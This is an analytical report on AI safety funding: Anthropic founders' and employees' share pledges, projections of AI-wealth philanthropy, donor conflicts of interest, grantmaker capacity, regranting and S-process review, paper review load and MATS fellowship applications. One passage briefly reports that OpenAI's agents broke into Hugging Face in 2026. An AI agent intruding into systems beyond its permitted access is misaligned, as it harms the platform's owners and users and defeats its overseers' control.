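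Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. The pledge is worth $112 billion at the IPO offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026, using an estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. Both figures are based on the same share, about 10% of the company (80% of seven 1.8% stakes), so the pledge tripled in value within a year because the company's valuation rose. The pledge is voluntary and revocable, as Canelakes (2026) noted in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

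Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic has matched their gifts at varying rates, up to three shares for each one given. About half the staff take part, according to a company statement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). At the full rate, a gift of 1,000 shares at $83 each grows from $83,000 to $332,000. The added shares are Class N stock. *Form S-1* (2026), which Anthropic filed before listing, explains that these shares carry almost no voting rights but generally convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider.

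The match has a cost for other shareholders. Anthropic reported a large non-cash expense. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg treats this as an early sign of the wealth about to reach nonprofits. The expense doesn't show which charities will benefit or when they will have money to spend.

Many gifts will probably pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. The donor gives the shares to the charity, gets an immediate tax deduction and later recommends grants for the charity to make. The donor can't take the money back, but US law sets no general deadline for granting it. Such funds pay out about a quarter of their assets a year, according to *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026). An account that paid out a quarter of its remaining balance every year and earned nothing on its investments would still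 hold 42% of the original gift after three years.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5% of the company's own shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic does its safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value, and its main example of what the fund might do is help with AI's effects on workers. There is therefore little reason to expect the fund to pay for outside AI safety research.

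Restrictions on selling delay all of this. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes the timetable in the prospectus. On the first day, current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Four more batches of 303–353 million shares can be sold from dates between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion shares can be sold from shortly after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Not all the shares in these later batches belong to employees.

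Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, AsiaOne reported. Some had an earlier chance in February 2026, when the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell.

The table compares pledges, transfers to charitable vehicles and grants. Anthropic expects roughly 20% of its shares to go to the public good in total. The Public Benefit Fund accounts for 5% and the founders for 10%, which leaves about 5% for employees' pledges and the match.

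| Stage | What it includes | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | Founders' 80% | $112 billion at the offer price |
| Pledged | Public Benefit Fund | $55 billion at the offer price |
| Pledged, some perhaps already transferred | Employees' shares and the company match | $55 billion at the offer price |
| Transferred | Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, now in a nonprofit | Undisclosed |
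| Granted to AI safety | All the funders that Manifund tracks, expected for 2026 | $1.8 billion, much of it from a Facebook fortune |

The grants total less than 1% of the pledges, but they are the only money in the table that could have paid for research by now, and many of the largest are too recent to have produced much. The Anthropic listing therefore cannot be the cause of any decline or improvement in the quality of papers published by the end of 2026, except through what researchers and funders did in anticipation of it.

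### Projections for philanthropy as a whole

The most widely quoted forecast is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) by Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She expects about $370 billion in new charitable assets, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion in May 2026, would make up about 60% of those assets. If donors spend 10% of the total each year, they will give $37 billion a year to all causes. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites a range from Ransohoff of $37–100 billion a year.

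Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year describes what would happen if both companies listed and donors spent as quickly as Ransohoff assumed, so it is not a separate estimate. The total would equal four or five Gates Foundations but less than 10% of American giving. Its similarity to the $37.8 billion figure for the founders' pledge is a coincidence. That figure covers the whole pledge at an old valuation, not one year of giving.

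The 10% spending rate is the most doubtful assumption. Wealthy people have tended to give 1–1.5% of their wealth a year, a rate mentioned in Berger's debate with the political theorist Rob Reich in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* AI donors may give faster because many of them think the next few years will be decisive, but their demanding jobs and little experience of giving may slow them down. The table shows how much the rate matters, using Ransohoff's $370 billion and two hypothetical shares for AI safety.

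| Assets given each year | All causes | AI safety at 5% | AI safety at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.7 billion | $185 million | $740 million |
| 10% | $37 billion | $1.85 billion | $7.4 billion |

The results range from a tenth of the AI safety funding expected in 2026 to four times that funding. Nobody can say which end of the range is more accurate, because the donors are thousands of individuals who haven't yet chosen. Berger told Smith that, for the same reason, Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how large it would become.

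Past giving suggests that the money may go to many causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) directed more than $100 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Outside donors have given it over $300 million in recent years for global health and wellbeing. Other AI money will go to politics, where it is unclear what counts as AI safety spending. For example, Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation.

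### Donors with ties to AI companies

A donor who owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason not to fund research that could hurt the company. That donor might fund safer methods for building powerful models but not work on whether companies should stop building them. A grantee might soften a finding, or decide not to start a project, without being asked. The resulting papers could all be good while other questions go unstudied, and ratings of individual papers cannot reveal that gap.

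This can happen without bad faith. Someone who works at Anthropic probably believes that a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer, and will find research that fits this belief more promising. Many people at safety nonprofits share the same friends and outlook. Transformer expects Anthropic donors to favour model evaluations, alignment research and moderate governance proposals. It expects them to give much less to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

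The conflict of interest is most serious when a nonprofit checks a company's claims. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's development at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares might still depend on donations from people who do.

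So far there is more evidence of conflicting interests than of distorted research. PauseAI US's director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic by refusing to fund the group. But a funder that thought the group's approach ineffective would also refuse. Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is an "Anthropic Foundation". Tuna and Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson.

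Redwood Research is a partial counterexample. It received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and in 2026 it helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The grant helped sustain an organisation able to examine a serious failure at a leading company. However, OpenAI was Anthropic's main competitor, so the case does not show how willing Anthropic-linked donors would be to fund an equally thorough investigation of Anthropic.

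Some nonprofits deal with the problem by refusing money. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down gifts to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from the companies' staff when Transformer looked into it.

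A refusal policy protects one organisation, but the money may then go to a less careful competitor. The policy also works only if the nonprofit knows whose money it is taking. Donor-advised funds can make anonymous grants, and a large fund can combine gifts from many people. METR's approach would be harder to maintain if most philanthropic money came from AI wealth, because METR would have to find other donors willing to pay for expensive tests.

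In 2025, Coefficient Giving called for more AI safety funders, acknowledging its concentrated influence and asking others to correct its blind spots. It estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar its main donors spend on AI safety, because those donors avoid some kinds of work. Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting donors, but its reasoning is sound, because a good project that the largest funder won't support is likely to be short of money.

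New donors help only if they choose differently from existing funders. Coefficient Giving invites people who can give at least $250,000 a year to do so through its funds, which is convenient for an engineer with little free time. If most Anthropic employees accept, the field will have more donors but nearly the same judgement about what to fund. Employees who choose what to fund themselves may bring useful technical knowledge. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford University and a critic of effective altruism, would welcome their spending on improving the AI industry, which they understand better than most of the causes they could support.

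### Differences from the surge of 2022

The funders that Manifund tracks expect to give about 15 times as much in 2026 as the four main funds gave in 2022. Resolution's unconditional $108 million alone is more than three times what the FTX Future Fund gave to AI safety.

The Future Fund depended on one crypto exchange and one founder, while current grants come mostly from a foundation that has been giving for over a decade. Anthropic's shares belong to many people and represent a business with real customers. But this funding is less diversified than the number of donors suggests, because money for independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

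Once grantees have the money, they face less legal risk than FTX grantees did. When a company goes bankrupt after a fraud, its estate can demand the return of earlier payments, which is called a clawback. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project and has written about the expected donations, argued in Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not face such clawbacks even if the whole AI industry collapsed. The greater risk now comes before the gift, because a founder can change their mind or the shares can lose value while an employee waits to sell.

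The number of people deciding which AI safety work gets funded could rise or fall. In 2022, the Future Fund spread AI grantmaking among more than 100 part-time regrantors. In 2026, Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of all AI safety grants, with only about 70 staff working on them. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and if half of them give, there will be some 2,600 new donors. These donors could fund a much wider range of research than the field has now, or they could let the same few advisers choose for them.

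## How grants and papers are reviewed when volume rises

A funder finds projects, screens out unsuitable ones, asks experts about the rest, decides which to fund, and later checks what the money achieved. When proposals arrive faster than the funder can hire people to read them, it has to shorten some of these steps, and different shortcuts lead to different mistakes.

### Where funders save time

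Funders can wait for applications or look for projects themselves, for example by writing up an idea for a new organisation and pitching it to possible founders. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years until early 2026, described both approaches in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). Looking for projects takes a lot of time, but a busy funder that skips it will see only the work of people who already know to apply. Coefficient Giving recently paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for this search.

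The first screen is the easiest step to speed up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on outside evaluators called recommenders. One of them wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the fund asked recommenders in 2026 to spend one hour scoring their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The recommender found this impossible and thinks they read no application in full that round. Many recommenders worked from AI summaries. A reader can recognise a familiar name or a popular topic in 20 seconds, so a screen this quick is most likely to reject unknown people and ideas that take a page to explain.

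Slower reviewers also reject good work when they run out of time. ACX Grants, a programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten that covers many causes, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), some of the rejected ideas were great, but the reviewers could not study them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them.

Expert advice matters most when grantmakers can't judge the work themselves. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical approach to alignment after engaging relatively little with its central ideas. He had found nobody who could explain it simply, and relied on good references and on Kosoy's comments in other discussions. With less time, a funder would probably reject work like this as unreadable or fund it on reputation alone. Experts also know only their own circles. When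 the same fund paid for an alignment workshop in Japan, its evaluator felt good about the British and American guests but found the Japanese researchers harder to assess.

Coefficient Giving and the FTX Future Fund (with its 72-hour approvals) both chose to require fewer approvals, which can save weeks but risks letting bad grants through. Delays also do harm. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject plausibly good proposals, or leave them waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them.

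Following up on past grants is the easiest step for funders to skip, because no applicant is waiting for it, but it can improve later decisions. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of Alexander Turner's alignment research, but recommended another $220,000 because he had seen Turner produce more insight than expected over several earlier grants. Other follow-ups are less conclusive. One evaluator felt shaky about a $200,000 grant to the forecasting platform Manifold Markets in early 2022, later felt very good about it, and by June 2023 was more confused about its value than before.

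The table uses invented numbers to show how these errors add up. Thirty of every 100 proposals are good, except in the last column, where the second 100 include only 15 good ones because the money has attracted weaker applicants. Careful reviewers fund 80% of the good proposals and 10% of the weak ones, while hurried reviewers fund 60% and 20%.

| | Careful, 100 proposals | Hurried, 100 proposals | Hurried, 200 proposals, same mix | Hurried, 200 proposals, weaker mix |
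|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work funded | 24 | 18 | 36 | 27 |
| Weak work funded | 7 | 14 | 28 | 31 |
| Good work rejected | 6 | 12 | 24 | 18 |

Reviewing proposals faster can be the right choice if it lets a funder read twice as many of the same average quality, since it then funds 36 good projects instead of 24. If the new applicants are weaker, the funder gains only three good projects and funds more than four times as many weak ones. A funder that follows up its grants can count the good and weak projects it funded, but to count the good ones it rejected, someone would have to track the rejected applicants too, which funders rarely do.

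### What an acceptance rate can show

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund made 327 grants and paid out $12.16 million, or about $37,000 per grant, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023*. Its median response time was 29 days, and it accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (those it turned down at first glance).

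The fund raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available. By its own scores, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The 50.0% rate is an average over 16 months that include this change, so although it is close to the 54% of late 2021, it doesn't show that the fund kept its standards while its workload doubled.

An acceptance rate depends on who applies as well as on how strict the reviewers are, so the rate alone can't show whether standards changed during a surge. Suppose a fund accepts 50 of 100 applications, and then another 100 arrive, of which only 20 meet the same standard. The overall rate falls to 35%, even though the reviewers are as strict as before. If they had lowered their standard enough to accept 50 of the new applications, the rate would have stayed at 50%.

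The acceptance rate also depends on which applications are counted. If both published rates are based on the same 327 grants, the fund decided on about 874 applications and desk-rejected about 220 of them. But the monthly averages add up to nearly 1,200 applications, some of which may have been withdrawn or still awaiting a decision in April 2023. Counting all the applications received would give an acceptance rate of just over 27%.

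Acceptance rates show applicants' odds and, roughly, how much sorting reviewers have to do. Applying the new bar to old scores, as Bergal and colleagues did, is a better way than acceptance rates to check whether standards changed, although it assumes that evaluators scored consistently. Having current reviewers assess a sample of old applications, without seeing the original decisions, would provide stronger evidence.

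### Dollars per grantmaker

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including managers, advisers and people in related roles would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. He estimated that these people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026.

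If the 2025 total was about $566 million, each grantmaker directed $9–19 million on average. That average would be $17–33 million at $1 billion a year, and $31–62 million at the $1.85 billion that Manifund's bulletin implies for 2026. Hazell was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But even if there were 120 grantmakers, each would direct more than $8 million a year on average at the $1 billion level.

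If 45 grantmakers split $1 billion evenly, each would handle about $22 million. Whether one person can handle that much depends on the size of the grants. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees and hiring. A grantmaker who did the same would have roughly 1,200 hours a year for grants.

| Average grant | Example of a funder with this average | Grants per grantmaker per year | Hours per grant |
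|---|---|---|---|
| $37,000 | Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | about 600 | 2 |
| $390,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 57 | 21 |
| $1.8 million | Coefficient Giving | 12 | 97 |

An Open Philanthropy staff member once guessed that it took 13 to 75 hours to distribute each grant. Those hours include time spent on applications that the grantmaker rejects, so a successful applicant gets less time than that. At that pace, a grantmaker could not distribute $22 million a year in $37,000 grants but could easily do so in $1.8 million grants. A funder whose money grows faster than its staff will therefore tend to make larger grants, whether or not small projects have become less promising.

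When grants are larger, more money also depends on each judgement. If every grant has an even chance of turning out well, a grantmaker who makes 600 a year will almost always see between 45% and 55% succeed. One who makes 12 a year will see three or fewer successes, or nine or more, about one year in seven. The average success rate is the same, but a single bad year can waste most of a large budget, and a grantmaker learns much less from 12 outcomes than from 600.

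The organisations that receive the money also take on some of the judging. When a foundation gives $20 million to a research group, the group's leaders decide whom to hire and which projects to run. They often know the research better than the foundation does, so they may make better choices. But a young researcher with an unusual idea then has to convince one of a few directors, most of whom have research plans of their own.

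### Borrowing methods from other foundations

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks AI safety funders are also short of the right experience. The critic checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of grantmaking staff at five funders, including Coefficient Giving, and found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. Most had learned the job inside effective altruism. Years of practice may not have made them much better, because grantmakers in AI governance rarely find out quickly what worked.

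One critic had spent five years helping American counties award grants for homelessness services. Applicants knew in advance how their proposals would be scored. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and the organisers averaged their scores and published the results. The critic later ran an AI policy group and never learned what results its donors expected.

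Progress on alignment is much harder to count than apartments, so a points system could push funders further towards measurable work. The critic's proposal partly deals with this by letting grantmakers ignore the score if they explain why in writing. Written criteria would be useful even without points. If grantmakers write down what they expect from a grant before they approve it, another person can check the prediction two years later. This takes perhaps an hour per grant, and it becomes more useful as a funder hires people who don't know its unwritten standards.

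### Regranting in 2026

Regranting adds grantmakers without a foundation having to hire them. Manifund has run an AI safety regranting programme since 2023, and in its 2025 round it gave 13 regrantors about $2 million to distribute. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because those people know of a few good projects others have missed. This is plausible, but it implies that each regrantor's choices will get worse as the budget grows, so the programme has to expand mainly by adding people.

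Manifund's regranting programme is small so far. *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants from 22 regrantors since the programme began, worth $5.1 million in total. In the 2025 round, which ran until mid-2026, the average grant was about $14,000. Some grants paid for a student's trip to a conference. Five projects received about 43% of the money, and the largest recipient, the research group Forethought, got $365,000 from five regrantors. The round made up less than 0.5% of AI safety giving in 2025, and one full-time grantmaker at a large foundation directs several times as much in a year.

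Manifund is seeking $5 million for its next round, which would have about 35 regrantors. The round would need to be almost four times as large to reach 1% of 2026 giving.

### Combining several evaluators' valuations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, which combines the valuations of several evaluators without requiring them to agree. For each applicant, evaluators draw a curve showing how much good each extra dollar would do. The first $100,000 might keep a group running, while the fifth might pay for a nicer office. Software then has the evaluators take turns giving the next slice of money to the applicant where they think it would do the most good. Donors draw similar curves for the evaluators, so a donor might trust one with the first $2 million and another with the next million. The fund's evaluators discuss simulated results and revise their curves before the donors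 make their final decisions.

When evaluators have their own budgets, a project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, whereas a committee might require a majority. This gives unpopular research a better chance of being funded, but it also makes one evaluator's mistake more likely to get through. Donors can respond by giving that evaluator less money to distribute.

In practice, the process has struggled with the number of applications. The 2026 round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, and the fund told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. Split equally, that time would have allowed 9 minutes per proposal, down from 15 the year before. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that its author spent much longer than 30 hours and thought some recommenders' curves did not represent their views. One recommender's initial curves assigned no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7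 million, and the recommender changed some of them after the author objected. A recommender, possibly the same one, replied that the limit made more sense in context.

The fund takes about five months from deadline to decision, and an applicant's plans may have changed by then. The author still guessed that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part four times, described the 2026 process as "clearly breaking down" under the load in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). He remained positive overall and thought the tools and the available projects had both improved.

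An organiser replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide the rest among themselves. The fund had also approved more than $8 million in faster grants in April and May. The organiser answered complaints about the long application form by saying that a shorter one would attract more low-effort proposals, which would take attention from serious ones. This trade-off is real, and AI writing tools have probably made it worse by making long forms easy to fill in. The form may now burden conscientious applicants more than careless ones.

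Other funders use short application forms. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes a $10 million call on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. The initial application should take under an hour, and a final decision is due within eight weeks.

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, keeps the core of the S-process but lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise. The application form has four required sections. Staff read each application first and add star ratings and a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied, and some donors may give trusted individuals a budget for immediate grants.

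Donors who like the same project share its cost in proportion to how much they are giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $10 million and wants a project to have $100,000, while another is giving $5 million and wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so the first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000. This makes donors less tempted to wait for someone else to pay. Such waiting can leave a good project unfunded for months.

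Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and the grants were final by mid-November, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. The plan allowed two months from deadline to recommendation, less than half the Survival and Flourishing Fund's five months. It is much too early to compare the research the two processes funded.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them. An evaluator trusted with $2 million would earn $40,000 for a first round that takes at least 60 to 80 hours, which should make it easier to recruit busy experts. But evaluators earn more by winning donors' confidence, and donors will not know for years whether that confidence was justified.

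The platform also draws on many of the same people as older funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who both evaluate for Lightcone Commons, as recommenders. Caleb Parikh, another evaluator, heads the Long-Term Future Fund, which is also one of the donors. Better software can save these people time, but it does little to reduce the field's dependence on their opinions. Several of them also lead organisations that raise money from the same donors.

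### Looking back at old grants

Retrospective evaluation could show which grantmakers deserve more money. Manifund recently reviewed its early regrants and highlighted $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculated that if the $143,000 had been a startup investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's entire budget to date.

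This calculation measures success by how much another funder later gave. A large grant is some evidence of quality, because Coefficient Giving presumably looked at the group's research. But the money also went to a merged organisation with new leaders and new plans, and Resolution has had only a few months to produce anything. If funders treat one another's grants as proof of good judgement, each funder who repeats a mistake can make it look more justified.

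Other examples are more convincing because people used the results. Manifund regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which became a tool that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the internals of AI models. They gave $190,000 for a set of questions on hazardous knowledge that became a standard test of whether a model has "unlearned" it. Manifund acknowledges that its $335,000 grant to Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is less impressive because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

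However, these are the programme's best grants, and Manifund chose most of them with help from an AI ranking. A list of successes can show that regranting sometimes finds excellent projects early. To show that regrantors choose better than foundation staff, an independent reviewer would have to judge random samples of the grants each group made and the applicants each group rejected. Privacy complicates this, as 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

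### Who reviews the papers

Grantmakers judge applicants partly by their published research, so poor review of papers makes grant applications harder to judge. Empirical alignment papers mostly go to machine-learning conferences, where volunteers review them. Much conceptual work appears on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where readers may comment but are not required to.

Conferences have found enough reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025 and had about 20,500 reviewers. Conferences recruit many reviewers from among the authors, so the number of reviewers rises more or less automatically with the number of papers, but the number of experienced reviewers does not.

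NeurIPS has tested whether growth made its decisions more random. In 2014, and again in 2021 when it received about five times as many papers, it sent roughly a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Since each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated the process. The 2014 result was similar, so growth doesn't seem to have made the decisions noisier, but they were already very noisy. The experiment came before most of the growth in AI safety funding, and it measured only whether reviewers agreed.

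Reviewers from general machine learning can check whether an experiment supports its stated result, but they may know much less about whether that result is relevant to the safety of far more capable systems. For example, Turner's early work included mathematical theorems about when AI systems would seek power. Habryka thought the work was worth doing but regretted its formal, academic presentation, which led people to read too much into the results. Turner seems to have regretted the presentation too. A reviewer could have checked every proof without preventing people from overinterpreting the results.

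Forum readers are often better placed to catch such problems, and their discussions also influence funding, as the grants to Turner and Kosoy show. But forums do not assign reviewers when more posts arrive. A few experienced people choose what to read, and a newcomer whose post gets no comments learns nothing about its quality. Users reassess older posts in LessWrong's annual review, but this helps mainly with the most prominent ones. Review capacity has therefore probably fallen further behind the volume of work on forums than at conferences, although conference reviewers may be less qualified to judge the argument for safety.

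More money is only one reason for the growing number of papers. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as it explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions across all its subjects had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. AI safety funding cannot explain much of this growth. Even if the whole $1.85 billion expected for 2026 went into papers at $100,000 each, it would pay for about 1,500 a month, or less than 8% of the increase.

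Within AI safety, money could account for a much larger share of the growth. One way to estimate that share is to compare AI safety with fields that use the same writing tools but have flat budgets. If papers doubled in those fields and quadrupled in AI safety, the tools would explain the first doubling, and money or wider interest in AI would explain the second. Wider interest matters, since RLHF papers rose 70-fold between 2021 and 2025, about ten times as much as recorded AI safety grants.

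The cap on submissions per person should reduce growth from writing tools, which let each person produce more papers, but not growth from grants, which mainly bring in more people. Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At two papers each, that requires at least 21,000 submitters, so a small group of very prolific people cannot account for most of the volume. Writing tools could still explain some of the growth, because co-authors can take turns submitting and AI tools also help people write a first paper that they would never have finished alone.

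The best way to ease the load on reviewers depends on why submissions are rising. Newcomers who enter the field on grants may be able to review other people's work within a few years, while writing tools add papers without adding qualified reviewers. Donors could pay experienced researchers to review more, but this would leave them less time for their own work and for training newcomers.

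## New entrants and the supply of mentors

AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, according to McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). About 600 of them did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical problems. The field grew about 40% a year. At that rate, half the people have less than about two years' experience, even if nobody leaves. Newcomers learn research mainly by working with experienced researchers, who are often the same people funders ask to judge proposals.

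McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work, then chose a number by intuition. The totals for 2022 and 2025 are useful, but the yearly curve is not, because it uses each organisation's 2025 size for every year since its founding. The 2010 total, for example, includes the 30 safety researchers Google DeepMind had in 2025. The curve can fall only when an organisation closes, so it can't show whether the field shrank in 2023.

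The 2025 total may also be too low. A reader noticed that McAleese's new dataset had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old one had fewer than 50. If McAleese tends to find people years after they start, the true number today could be 50–100% higher. McAleese attributed the revision partly to adding organisations and partly to the new assumption about their size. The count also seems to leave out most trainees.

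McAleese fitted growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Extending both by a year gives about 1,400 people in 2026, while the giving that Manifund tracks is on course to roughly triple. The projection is crude, but funding is clearly growing much faster than staff.

### Applications and places

The most detailed application records come from MATS, which its co-director Ryan Kidd describes as the largest AI safety research fellowship. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London, and gives them a stipend and housing. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd said that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, which implies that fewer than 100 people applied. The later application counts in the table come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

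| Cohort | Completed applications | Places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 95 | 31 | 33% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 7% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | about 100 | 8% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 126 offers | 6% |

The jump in applications in Summer 2026 may not be real. The Summer 2026 count seems to include everyone who finished the first stage of the application, while the Summer 2025 count covers only people who finished every stage. Kidd put the Summer 2025 acceptance rate at 4.3% of first-stage applicants, which implies about 2,300 of them. On that basis, applications did not grow between the two summers, and getting in became slightly easier.

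Application counts also overstate the number of new people. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the Summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Adding up applications to different programmes would count many people several times.

Applicants do not appear to have become less qualified, judging by their degrees. In MATS's table, the share with doctorates rose from 20% in Summer 2024 to 28% in Winter 2025–26, and the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. In its written summary, MATS states the opposite. The table then shows the doctorate share falling to 8% in Summer 2026, but the percentages for that summer add up to only 75%, so some records are probably missing.

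SPAR, a remote programme that allows part-time work and pays no stipend, took about 300 people in one 2025 batch, three times as many as MATS.

### Whether money drew people in

Money can attract people who would otherwise have done something else, or pay for places for people who already wanted to join. MATS's admissions illustrate the second effect. In Summer 2026, research groups ranked 189 applicants, of whom MATS made offers to 126 and waitlisted 63, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* With more money and mentor time, MATS could have filled 50% more places with people its mentors had already picked out.

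More funding has led fairly directly to more places. MATS was already well funded by Coefficient Giving when Kidd asked donors for more money for 2026 to expand its cohorts to 120 fellows and add a third cohort each year. It held its first autumn cohort in 2026.

It is much harder to tell whether money made more people want to work on AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Public interest in AI rose sharply just as funding for AI safety fell by about a third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss of funding cut applications by 20% and ChatGPT raised them by 50%. Applications would rise by 20% overall, and an observer might conclude that funding made no difference. Since 2024, funding and public interest have risen together, so an observer can easily make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of both to funding.

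The timing of applications is only weak evidence of why people enter the field. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund kept rising in early 2023, even though the fund had raised its bar. ChatGPT may have brought in new people, but some applicants may have lost FTX money and needed another funder. MATS had expected its outreach to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but wrote in 2023 that it had not yet seen a massive influx. Its cohorts stayed at about 60 fellows from late 2022 to early 2024, mostly because that was how many people it could support.

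Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after Summer 2023 because of feedback from alumni. In Summer 2026 it offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. Completed applications rose by 23% between Summer 2024 and Summer 2025, and a higher stipend is unlikely to explain the increase. But applicants may care more about the well-paid jobs that can follow a fellowship than about three months' pay.

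Applications for Summer 2027, which open on 17 December, will provide a better test. The stipend is $19,200, which brings it back to about $40 an hour. A sudden jump in applications would suggest that pay matters, particularly if similar programmes with unchanged stipends saw none.

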